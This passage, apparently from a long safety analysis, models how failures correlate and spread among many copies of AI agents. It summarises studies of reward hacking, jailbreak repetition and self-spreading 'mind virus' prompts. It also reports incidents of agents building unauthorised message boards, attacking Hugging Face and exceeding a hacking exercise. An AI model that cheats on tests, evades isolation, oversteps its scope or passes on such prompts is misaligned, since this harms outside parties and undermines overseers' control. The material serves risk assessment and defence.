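Both models failed in 10 runs out of 100, so the estimate of p is 10% for each. For model B, the estimated variance between runs on an input with k failures in ten runs is k(10 − k)/90. This is 0.1 for inputs 4 and 7 and zero for the rest, or 0.02 on average. The ten failure rates (0.9, 0.1 and eight zeros) have a variance of 0.08. Some of that is chance, since ten runs measure each rate only roughly. Subtracting a tenth of the average variance between runs corrects for this and leaves 0.078, so the estimate of ρ is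 0.078/(0.078 + 0.02), or 0.80. The same steps give a ρ of 0.02 for model A.

When one copy of model B fails, another copy with the same input also fails 80% of the time, compared with 11% for model A, so asking a second copy of model B rarely helps. Model B looks more dependable because two of its copies with the same input get the same result 96% of the time, compared with 82% for model A. But they agree because its behavior has little randomness, and it fails on input 4 as consistently as it succeeds on the other inputs.

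This ρ applies to copies that face the same input. If two copies share an input a fraction w of the time and otherwise have unrelated inputs, the correlation between them is wρ. With w at 1%, model B's 0.80 becomes 0.008. Copies with different tasks may still share an input, such as the same poisoned tool reply. To test for this, the operator can treat the poisoned reply as the shared input and give each copy a different task.

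The estimate of ρ depends as much on the mix of inputs as on the model. The same model would have a ρ near 0 on equally difficult inputs and near 1 on a mixture of inputs it almost always gets right and inputs it almost always gets wrong. A ρ measured on a public benchmark is therefore weak evidence about ρ in a particular deployment.

### Repeated runs of one model

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, estimated the intraclass correlation (ρ) for models available in October 2025. They ran most models 64 times per question on two benchmarks, GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, and FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several documents. On FRAMES, GPT-5 with web search answered 77% of questions correctly, with a ρ of 0.50, and GPT-4o with web search answered 64% correctly, with a ρ of 0.74. If a model's overall failure rate is p, then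 after one copy fails on a question, the chance that another copy fails on it is p + ρ(1 − p), or about 61% for GPT-5 and 83% for GPT-4o.

Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high ρ as good because it means that a benchmark result is repeatable, but someone running thousands of copies has reason to see it as bad. A low ρ isn't always reassuring either, because it measures only shared failure in excess of chance. Their lowest ρ was 0.30, for GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, where it got 93% of answers wrong. At that failure rate, most copies fail together whatever the correlation.

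The estimate also depends on the number of runs. For that same case, it fell steadily from 0.43 with two runs per question to 0.30 with 64. Their formula uses the raw variance of the question averages without subtracting the part due to chance, and that omission would explain most of the drop. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which compares configurations of agents on the same task, does subtract it.

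Chen found an even higher correlation, 0.80, between the errors of repeated runs of a single strong model on multiple-choice questions. The errors of different models with similar accuracy had a correlation of 0.42.

These failure rates are far higher than an operator would accept from a safeguard. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), which addresses a puzzle about repeated attempts, provides evidence on less common failures. If every attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability q, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − q)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. Yet earlier researchers had found that, across a set of problems, the share still unsolved shrinks only as a power of k. With an exponent of one half, for example, making four times as many attempts only halves that share.

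Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed attempts at 128 mathematics problems and repeated attempts to jailbreak Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 with 159 harmful requests. For each problem or request, the chance that every attempt missed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as independence predicts, which agrees with Bay and Yearick's finding. The overall decline was slower because success rates varied widely, and a small fraction of problems and requests had extremely low ones. For a jailbreak, the model fails when the attacker succeeds, so q(x) is the attacker's success rate. A request with a zero in a table like the one above may therefore still work once in ten thousand attempts, and a large population would soon make that many.

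In most of this data, the rates varied only up to a maximum, which was often around 0.01 or 0.1. Schaeffer and colleagues could fit the distributions well only after adding a parameter for that maximum. The ordinary beta distribution in the last section extends up to 1, so it would exaggerate the worst periods for inputs like these.

METR's data on cheating, published in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, show that such a ceiling can't be assumed. OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 0.7% of runs across one large collection of tasks, but on one task from another collection it cheated in every run METR generated. An operator who knew only the 0.7% figure would expect about seven of 1,000 copies to cheat, but if all 1,000 were doing that one task, nearly all would cheat. METR suggests that agents cheated more often in the second collection partly because they could see all of the scoring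 code. Adding an instruction not to cheat to the prompt of one task made almost no difference. When METR asked, the model could often recognise that the user would not have wanted it to cheat.

Risky actions also cluster in certain scenarios when the models differ. *The Shadow Self* (2026) tested 21 models on a set of scenarios. A tenth of the scenarios accounted for about 37% of all risky actions, and a fifth accounted for 63%.

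On short factual questions, the failures that remain as models improve seem to be mostly shared. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen and Llama models of various sizes questions about trivia and science. They took 16 answers to each question and looked for errors that all 16 repeated in substance. Larger models made far fewer errors that changed from run to run, but the repeated errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common.

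In that situation p falls while ρ rises. Suppose a model always fails on 5% of questions and fails half the time on another 20%. Its p is 15% and its ρ is 0.61. If a better version still always fails on the 5% but never fails on the 20%, p drops to 5% and ρ rises to 1.

On long tasks, however, errors seem to be less consistent across copies. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) ran models at least 30 times per question and divided their errors into a consistent part (bias) and a part that changes from run to run (variance). The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of error that came from variance. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

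In the programming tasks, if a run fails a particular software test with probability q, the squared bias is q² and the variance is q(1 − q), which add up to q. The share due to variance is then 1 − q, the chance that a second run passes a test that the first run failed. A higher share means that copies are less likely to fail the same test.

The multiple-choice results need more careful interpretation, because copies that choose different wrong options count as inconsistent even though they all fail. With that reservation, Hägele and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Tan and colleagues. Hägele and colleagues found that larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though the second trend was noisier. Copies of an agent that spend hours on a task may therefore fail more independently than copies of a chatbot answering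 a short question, unless something in their situation, like METR's visible scoring code, pushes them all towards the same mistake.

### Copies compared with people

None of the figures so far compares models with people, who aren't expected to fail independently either. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, gave 301 people and 16 language models the same twelve requests, such as to name any city, colour or month. In one version of the experiment, any valid answer would do. In another, respondents tried to give the same answer as an unseen partner, and in the third, they tried to give a different one. Each model answered each request 50 times in each version. The agreement rate is the chance that two randomly chosen respondents give the same answer. For the models, the table below shows the rate between copies of the same model, averaged over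 all 16.

| Aim | Two people agree | Two copies agree |
|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% |

Agreement on a question with no wrong answer is a failure only when the aim is to differ. When that was the aim, copies failed almost seven times as often as people. The rate varied widely by model, from 11% for DeepSeek-R1 to 93% for Gemma 3 27B. The models' written reasoning usually contained a sensible plan to pick something obscure, but copies with the same plan often picked the same obscure thing.

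Ballestero and colleagues tried several ways to make the copies answer differently. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy lowered agreement by only two percentage points. Setting the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to its maximum helped more, as did giving each copy a persona based on one of the human participants, but the copies still did much worse than people. Asking the models to list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random lowered agreement to 12%. The copies evidently had enough answers to choose from, and explicitly choosing at random worked better than a general instruction to be different.

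The 58% is exaggerated because the instructions told the models to think thoroughly in the two versions with a partner but not in the first version. Adding that instruction to the first version reduced agreement from 57% to 45% for the models still available, which is still three times the human rate. These are parlour games with nothing at stake, but they show that copies tend to agree even without an attacker, a hidden fault or any contact with each other.

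### Why averaging over more copies stops helping

Operators sometimes use many copies precisely to reduce error, for example by averaging their forecasts. Suppose each copy's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of N errors consists of N terms of σ² and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

The term containing N shrinks towards zero as copies are added, but ρσ² remains. With ρ at 0.5, ten copies reduce the variance to 55% of a single copy's, a hundred reduce it to 50.5%, and no number of copies can get it below 50%.

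The same formula applies to the share of a population that fails. With a p of 10^−4, a million copies have 100 failures on average. If the failures are independent, the number typically varies by about 10 (one standard deviation), so the operator can plan for roughly 100. If ρ is only 0.01, the standard deviation is about 1,000, and some periods will have thousands of failures.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured the floor for AI traders in a simulated market. Seven models each responded to 64 scenarios, which varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' views. The researchers averaged five responses per model and scenario, then removed the part of each model's trading that the gap explained, leaving its reaction to everything else.

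The variance of this remainder was 0.021 for a single model and had a floor of 0.010, which implies a ρ of just under 0.5. Adding more such models could therefore remove only about half of the variance. When Ross and colleagues drew random groups of two to eight models, the variance of the group's average followed the formula closely.

The floor of 0.010 applies to a mixture of different models. Copies of a single model differ only in their random sampling, and averaging five responses had already removed most of that variation. The floor for copies should therefore be higher, between 0.010 and 0.021 for a typical model in the group.

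In further simulations by Ross and colleagues, correlated trading helped or harmed the market depending on whether the information the traders shared was true. The simulations mixed copies of one model with traders who bought and sold at random. As the copies' share of the market grew, the price followed the asset's true value more closely. The effect reversed when every copy received the same eight comments each round, all claiming that the signal of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high. The pricing error then grew with the copies' share, reaching five to seven times the error of a market with random traders alone. With neutral comments, every order from Claude Sonnet 4.6 pushed the price towards its true value, but with the misleading ones only 42% did. The misleading comments also told the traders to act on the lower value, so the experiment partly tested whether they would obey planted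 instructions. It also simulated only one asset, with three repetitions per setting.

### Why pairwise correlation is not enough

The variance of an average depends only on the behaviour of single copies and pairs, but the all-fail rate, which is how often every member of a group fails on the same input, depends on more than that. Chen proves this with three models that each get half of all questions wrong. Any two of them are both wrong on a quarter of questions, as independence predicts, so every pairwise correlation is zero. The table below shows two arrangements that fit this description, each with four equally likely cases.

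| Arrangement | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | All-fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never all wrong | none wrong | A and B wrong | A and C wrong | B and C wrong | 0 |
| Sometimes all wrong | only A wrong | only B wrong | only C wrong | A, B and C wrong | 1/4 |

Three independent models would all be wrong on one question in eight.

Copies of one model that sample independently can't reproduce this exact example, because for them a correlation of zero means that q(x) is the same for every input, which makes them fully independent. Once ρ is above zero, it no longer determines how often all the copies fail. For example, one model might fail half the time on 2% of inputs and never on the rest, while another always fails on about 0.5% of inputs and fails 0.5% of the time on the rest. Both have a p of 1% and a ρ of 0.49. If twenty copies receive the same input, all of them fail on about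 one in 50 million inputs with the first model and one in 200 with the second.

The operator can avoid the problem by counting larger groups directly. In the invented results for model B, all three copies failed in 84 of the 120 possible groups of three on input 4, and in no group on any other input. The all-fail rate for three copies given the same input is therefore 7% across all inputs, compared with 0.1% if the copies failed independently. For very large groups, the rate approaches the share of inputs on which failure is certain.

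Chen measured the all-fail rate for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The main test covered the 330 questions that all 67 models had answered from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Every model got the same 17 questions wrong, an all-fail rate of 5.2% (95% interval: 3.0% to 8.1%).

Chen used a one-factor model to test whether pairwise correlations could have predicted the observed all-fail rate. Each AI model gets a hidden score on each question, made up of a part common to all the AI models and a part of its own. An answer counts as wrong when the score falls below a threshold. With the correlation between hidden scores set to its measured average of 0.78, the predicted all-fail rate is about 2.1%. The observed rate is 2.5 times higher, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4 times. Giving each pair of AI models its own correlation raised the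 prediction only to 2.3%.

A model of hidden scores requires the correlation between those scores, which is 0.78 here. The correlation between the recorded right and wrong answers is only 0.53, because reducing a score to right or wrong discards information. An earlier version of Chen's analysis mistakenly put the lower figure into the one-factor model, which then predicted an all-fail rate of 0.16% and made the excess look like a factor of 32.

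Chen attributes the remaining excess to questions that every model gets wrong, which are a common cause in the sense of the last section. A smooth one-factor model can't account for such questions. The excess also grew with the size of the group, as expected from a common cause, from none for two models to a factor of 2.5 for all 67. Predictions from pairs therefore underestimate joint failure by more as populations grow, making large populations look safer than they are.

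Whether all the models failed together depended more on the form of the question than on its subject. When 52 models took a multiple-choice test of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one model got each question right. When Chen removed the options from the same set of questions and gave them to 18 models, all of them failed on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results. Lucky guesses explain at least part of the difference, since 52 models guessing at random among four options would all miss only about one question in three million. In a programming test, which also had no options, 18 models all failed on 5 of 63 problems. Agents' work is mostly open-ended too, so multiple-choice tests are likely to understate how often agents all fail together.

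All of these rates are based on only a few events. The free-response figure also depends on the five AI judges that marked the answers. It ranges from 3 of 79 questions, if one judge's approval is enough to mark an answer correct, to 19, if all five must approve. A faulty answer key would make every model appear to fail, and a few bad keys would matter in a count of only 17. For the programming problems, Chen guarded against this by keeping only those whose reference solution passed the same tests. Newer models may solve some of the 17 mathematics questions.

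Most importantly, these failures are wrong answers, not misaligned actions. A model that fails on a hard mathematics problem usually lacks an ability, and many models can lack the same one. But a model that cheats or leaks data could have acted otherwise, and there is no reason to expect such failures to coincide at the same rate. The finding that o3 cheated in every run of one task is closer to what an operator needs to know, but it covers only that task and that model.

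## Allowing for failures that spread from copy to copy

All the limits so far assume that one copy's failure does not affect the others. But agents that work together read each other's messages, edit the same files and build on each other's accepted work, and any of these can spread a failure from one copy to another. Such a failure is more like an infection than a tumour, which grows mainly by cell division.

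Failures that spread between copies need different remedies from failures with a common cause, although many copies fail in the same period in both cases. Suppose a hundred copies fail because they all read the same poisoned web page. Blocking the page ends the problem, and cutting the links between copies does nothing. If instead one copy read the page and the other 99 failed after reading that copy's output, blocking the page comes too late, but cutting the links would have prevented most of the failures. An operator can often tell the two cases apart afterwards, because failures that spread occur one after another and follow the links between copies, whereas a common cause also affects copies that have no contact with each other.

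### A branching model

The reproduction number r is the average number of further copies that one failed copy causes to fail. If a failed copy's output reaches k others, and each of them has a chance b of failing because of it, r is k times b. The first failure leads to r more on average, those lead to r² more, and so on. When r is below 1, the average size of the whole cascade, counting the first failure, is

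1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r).

If each failure causes an average of r further failures, and r is below 1, the cascade always dies out, although a few last a while. The average cascade, including the first failure, affects two copies at r = 0.5 and ten at r = 0.9.

When r is above 1, a cascade may still die out by luck in its first few steps. Let q be the chance of that (a single number, unrelated to the earlier q(x)). If the first failure causes j others, the cascade dies out only if all j of their branches do, which has probability q^j. With many contacts and a small chance of failure at each, j follows a Poisson distribution with mean r, and averaging q^j over that distribution gives

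q = exp(r(q − 1)).

One solution is always q = 1. When r is greater than 1, there is also a smaller solution, which is the chance that the failure dies out.

With 10,000 copies, a separate failure probability s of 10^−5 and an r of 2, q is about 0.20, so each first failure has an 80% chance of starting a large cascade. The population has 0.1 first failures per period on average, so the chance of a large cascade in a given period is 1 − exp(−0.1 × 0.80), or about 7.7%. If any copy can reach any other, a large cascade stops only when it runs short of healthy copies. The share z that it reaches satisfies z = 1 − exp(−rz), which is the equation for q with z in place of 1 − q. A large cascade therefore reaches about 80% of the population.

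| r | Chance that one failure takes off | Chance of a large cascade among 10,000 copies | Copies that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 per cascade on average |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 10 per cascade on average |
| 1.1 | 18% | 1.7% | about 1,800 in a large cascade |
| 2 | 80% | 7.7% | about 8,000 in a large cascade |
| 3 | 94% | 9.0% | about 9,400 in a large cascade |

The chance that a failure starts somewhere in the population grows with N, as it does for cells. Doubling the population to 20,000 would raise that chance from 7.7% to almost 15%. Once a failure starts to spread, the number of copies it affects is more like the number affected by a common cause.

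If copies fail independently, an operator can tolerate a much higher failure rate when the disaster takes many failures rather than one. But when failures spread, with r at 2 and an accepted risk of 1%, s has to stay below about 1.3 × 10^−6 whether the disaster takes a hundred failures or five thousand. That is only slightly looser than the 10^−6 limit for preventing even one failure.

Tests on isolated copies would miss the problem because they would measure a failure probability of one in 100,000. The connected population averages about 600 failures across good and bad periods, so the failure probability per copy is about 6%.

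Below r = 1, spread affects how many failures follow the first, but not the chance of at least one failure. The averaging argument used earlier for correlated copies still works, and it gives a safe limit of s ≤ Kε(1 − r)/N for K failures. When r is just below 1, there is little margin for error in estimating it. If the true value is 0.1 higher than an estimate of 0.5, the average cascade grows from 2 copies to 2.5, but if it is 0.1 higher than an estimate of 0.9, the population is at the threshold of r = 1.

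A shared trigger can start several cascades at once, which makes it less likely that all of them die out. If ten copies fail together at r = 2, that chance is about one in eight million. r may also depend on N. A copy that exchanges messages with five others has the same k in a large population as in a small one, but if every copy reads one shared record, k is N − 1. Keeping r below 1 then requires b to be below about 1/N. As in Peto's problem, the safeguard that stops copies from imitating each other must therefore become more reliable as the population grows.

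### Cheating that agents pick up from teammates

Experiments on cheating at programming tasks provide evidence that agents fail because others have failed. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on six frontier models, with 20,111 agents in total, counting an agent again for each round it worked. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test required.

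Vaid used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, in most of the experiments. When agents running on it worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams of 4 or 16 and gave them a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents whose file showed a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

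In the opening round, when the file was still empty, 33% of agents in these teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and instructions without the sentence. Every copy in the original teams received the sentence, so it was a common cause of the first failures, which then spread.

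Agents cheated much more often when they could see one accepted cheat, and seeing three raised the rate only a little further. Among agents running on gpt-5.6-luna, 44% cheated with no accepted cheat in view, 96% with one and 100% with three. The corresponding figures were 9%, 86% and 94% for gpt-4.1, and 17%, 58% and 68% for gpt-5.6-terra.

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases when it could see an accepted cheat, and never copied the cheat. It was the only Anthropic model in the study, and Vaid notes that another group found Claude Opus 4.7 copying teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. So b can be close to zero for one model and close to one for another, and which model has the higher b may depend on the setting.

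The copying has two plausible explanations, which suggest different remedies. Agents may treat acceptance as permission. They often cited it in their written reasoning, and they copied the same cheat much less often when the record labelled it rejected, left it unlabelled or reported that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But the record also gives agents working code for passing the faulty test, which every honest program failed. That would explain why most agents still copied a cheat that the automatic check had rejected. When Vaid replaced the check with an AI reviewer, the reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats in the record also cheated.

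The table below shows how several changes affected gpt-5.6-luna. The rows come from different experiments, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Change | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| An honest agent's note in the record that it had stopped | 96% | 93% |
| One honest warning in the team chat, cheat unlabelled | 76% | 15% |
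| Two honest warnings in the team chat, cheat unlabelled | 76% | 3% |
| Warnings from honest agents in networks of 256 | 30% | 12% |

Warnings worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. Among agents warned in the chat, 82% cheated if the record already labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

The last row comes from 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem for five rounds and saw six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. On the first of two problems, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest did so 2% of the time.

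Some of this cheating can't have been copied. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, about 3% of the 191 agents whose behaviour Vaid hadn't fixed, so it can't account for 11% cheating in the first round. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated after seeing an empty record. Perhaps the agents inferred from those failures that honest code wouldn't pass. The later growth was about 40% a round, which would mean an r of about 1.4 if all of that growth came from copying.

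On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The model and network design were the same, so r evidently depends on the task too. An operator who had tried only that problem would have concluded that cheating doesn't spread. The experiments also cover only one kind of work with one kind of flaw, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on 7 to 13 July. Two METR researchers carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a security test called ExploitGym, with reduced safeguards, and had meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 of them used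 a message board that agents had set up without permission, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

METR also looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Participation in the attack climbed from about 20% to over 90% within a day, although some agents may have taken part only briefly.

The incident therefore gives very different rates depending on which agents are counted. The 700 participants are at most 3.5% of all the agents launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. They are about 58% of those who used the board, and the rate among the agents already there was over 90%. An operator estimating how much of a population such an event might involve needs the 3.5% figure. The 90% figure is closer to b, the chance that a copy fails once it is exposed, but the 533 were not a random sample, because agents usually came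 across the board while looking for a way to cheat.

About 95% of the agents involved ran on the same internal research model, which makes it hard to separate the influence of other agents from what the copies already had in common. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Many copies of one model were stuck on such tasks at the same time, a common cause of failure that would exist even if they never exchanged messages.

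The agents' stated reasons fit this reading. METR had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several labels for each. The model labelled 97 as wanting information about the program that would score their work, or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned wanting to help their peers. METR did not check these labels in detail, and the reasons an agent writes down may not be why it joined.

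Even so, contact between the agents clearly mattered. They were supposed to be working separately, but on the board they could use each other's discoveries and assign each other work. During its active periods, one coordinating agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received an assignment that traced back to it. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Its reasons combine a situation the agents shared, the impossible task, with influence that spread from its peers. OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among four patterns of misalignment behind the incident.

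The agents themselves did little to slow the spread. METR describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part. A few others considered alerting a human, but none did.

### Two routes to a sudden change

Anderson's analysis *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, distinguishes two ways many agents could become misaligned at about the same time. In agent-agent spread, ideas or behaviours pass from one agent to another. In environment-agent spread, agents share surroundings, such as a company's code repository or a popular website, and something in them sets off the same bad behaviour in every agent that encounters it. In this second route, a common cause triggers a latent fault that the agents share. The two routes can also combine, because a failed copy that edits a shared file changes the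 surroundings of all the others.

Anderson thinks developers underestimate such sudden turns. A safety case might rest on evidence that a model pursues no hidden goal from one task to the next, but by either route misalignment can arise within a single task, without such a goal. He is cautious about drawing conclusions from the Hugging Face incident because the agents that found the board were probably misbehaving already and may have been easier to influence.

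Experiments on failures that spread from agent to agent are recent. Lee and Tiwari (2024) described malicious prompts that copy themselves between agents much like a computer virus. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas and goals that an agent adopts and then persuades others to adopt. They had a language model rewrite candidate messages over many generations and kept those that spread best. Some messages promoted a belief, such as a love of whales or the supremacy of AI over people, while others called for an action, such as deleting a user's files.

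In one setting, six agents shared a coding project, and one of them began with the message in its system prompt. In the other, agents met in pairs and lost their context after every meeting, so a message could survive only if the agent wrote it into a file. Papadopoulos and colleagues state, in the terms used above, that a message tends to spread exponentially if agents meet more than 1/b others.

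In their tests, b depended heavily on where an agent stored the message. The agents had a file that the software inserted into the system prompt every time they started. Agents that had stored one of the action messages there passed it on in 55% of meetings, so two meetings each would be enough for growth. Agents that had stored it in an ordinary file passed it on in only 17%, mostly because they never mentioned it, and would have needed six meetings each.

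The messages that lasted longest included instructions to copy them word for word. Agents reworded other messages, which kept spreading after their original point was lost. One message initially stressed the importance of American technology, but later versions stressed a particular kind of computer system instead. A failure can thus turn into a different failure as it spreads, and a filter that looks for the original wording would miss it.

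Papadopoulos and colleagues nevertheless call the risk "real but currently limited". Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every action message they tried, though GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmful messages spread less well than harmless ones. The same method of breeding messages failed in a simulated social network, where other posts competed for attention and agents were more suspicious. The researchers found attempts on Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, but no very successful case. These results are reassuring about messages that researchers bred on purpose, but Anderson suggests they might instead show how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would arise and spread among real agents.

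Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, studied influence that a reader of the messages wouldn't notice. Some numbers happen to make a given model more likely to favour something unrelated. An instruction to love the number 613 made Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. The researchers gave such an instruction to the first of six agents in a chain, had each agent talk to the next, and discarded the rare conversations that mentioned the animal.

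Talking about any number changed the agents' answers, so the fair comparison is with randomly chosen numbers. Compared with those, the numbers linked to lions made the first agent about 20 times as likely to answer "lion", the second about six times and the sixth about twice. Of ten animals, nearly all showed a statistically significant effect at the third agent, but only three did at the sixth.

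A test closer to real harm asked three agents questions about common misconceptions. With numbers chosen to make the first agent less truthful, accuracy was 1.0 percentage point lower for the first agent, 0.6 for the second and 0.4 for the third than with numbers chosen to make the first agent more truthful. Weckbecker and colleagues call these effects modest. A bias that fades at every step resembles a cascade with r below 1. However, their agents were small open models passing messages along a line. The researchers expect networks in which one agent talks to many others to be more vulnerable, because most copies would be only a step or two from the source.

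### Lowering the reproduction number

Since r is k times b, an operator can lower it by reducing either the number of copies that a failure reaches or the chance that each of them fails as a result. Cutting links reduces the number of copies reached. In the coding teams of Papadopoulos and colleagues, far fewer agents adopted a message when its source could write to only one colleague and the rest could receive it only if that colleague passed it on. The arrangement of links may also matter. Cheating reached 34% of agents in Vaid's networks with random links and 26% in those where an agent's neighbours were also each other's neighbours, but the experiment had little power to detect such a difference. Restricting agents to local contact does not always prevent spread. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) cites a 1993 proof by Ellison, in evolutionary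 game theory, that an inferior strategy can spread rapidly through a population whose members interact only with their neighbours.

Separate records limit the damage even if r stays above 1. Suppose the operator divides 10,000 copies into 100 groups of 100, each with its own record that other groups can't access. If r is 2 inside each group, the chance that a cascade takes off somewhere is still about 7.7%, but about 80 copies fail instead of 8,000. Real partitions let some failures through to other groups. If each failed copy has a 1% chance of setting off a cascade in another group, a group with 80 failures sets off 0.8 further cascades on average. Because that is below 1, the failure reaches only five groups on average, or about 400 failed copies. At a 2% chance, each group sets off 1.6 further cascades on average, and the partition no longer contains the failure.

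Warnings can lower b. When Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph about self-spreading ideas to each agent's standing instructions, the agents became almost completely immune, even to new messages bred to overcome the warning. Some warned agents also persuaded infected ones to delete the message. If a share v of the copies is immune, r falls to r(1 − v), so at r = 2 protecting just over half of them is enough to stop the spread. An operator can usually warn every copy by editing one prompt, if someone has foreseen what to warn about. However, Vaid's agents had an explicit rule against cheating, and an accepted cheat overrode it. Warnings may also do little against the hidden biases in *Thought Virus*, because the messages contain nothing suspicious to recognise.

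Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see, and making sure warnings reach the team before the work gets that label. Both steps would stop the system from endorsing a failure. Deleting rejected work from the shared record might also help, because agents copied cheats that were labelled rejected, but Vaid has not tested this.

Quarantine isolates failed copies before they affect others. If the operator isolates a share h of failed copies in time, r falls to r(1 − h), so when r is 2, h must again be a little over half to bring r below 1. The operator has to act quickly, because at r = 2, ten rounds of transmission turn one failure into about 2,000 on average, and agents that exchange messages every few minutes could get through ten rounds within an hour.

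Restarting a copy with an empty context seems to remove much of what it has picked up. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat then cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. The figure was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. But a restart achieves little if the new copy reads the same files. Sharing files is often the reason for having a team, and the links that carry useful work between copies also carried the warnings.

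Clearing the shared record is not enough either if the copies are likely to start again. In early July, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI rebuilt the internal service that agents had been using as a message board, incidentally erasing their messages. Within days, agents had set up new boards. According to METR, the agent that founded the main new board didn't know that others had opened a different one about five hours earlier. Quarantining messages or single copies can't remove a tendency that every copy has. After the attack, OpenAI increased the isolation between agents, restricted their internet access and quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, which stopped every copy of it at once.

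## Testing the limit before adding more copies

A test of one AI copy is evidence about every copy, whereas a biopsy of one cell reveals almost nothing about damage in the next. An operator learns as much by running a thousand tasks through one copy, restarting it each time, as by giving one task to each of a thousand copies. The value of the test depends on how many different situations the tasks cover, since a good result in one may mean little in another.

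One run per situation may not be enough either. In mid-2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. At that rate, an evaluator who stopped after five runs would have had about a 30% chance of missing this behaviour.

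### What a test without failures proves

If each of n independent trials has a probability p of failing, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). This chance drops to 5% when np is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on p after n trials with no failures is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. One failure raises the bound to 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

The 95% means that if p were above the bound, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that p is 95% likely to be below the bound, because that probability also depends on what the assessor believed before the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, warns that the two notions of confidence have "radically different meanings", although people base decisions on both.

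With an accepted risk of 1%, a million independent copies need a p of about 10^−8, and supporting that limit takes 300 million trials without a failure. In general, it takes 3N/ε trials, each covering the same period as p. If that period is a day, showing that the population can run safely for one day takes 300 days of testing per planned copy, as much running as 300 days of full operation.

Repeating the same inputs makes a test look larger than it is. By the formula for the effective number of copies, n runs with m on each input are worth only about

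n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

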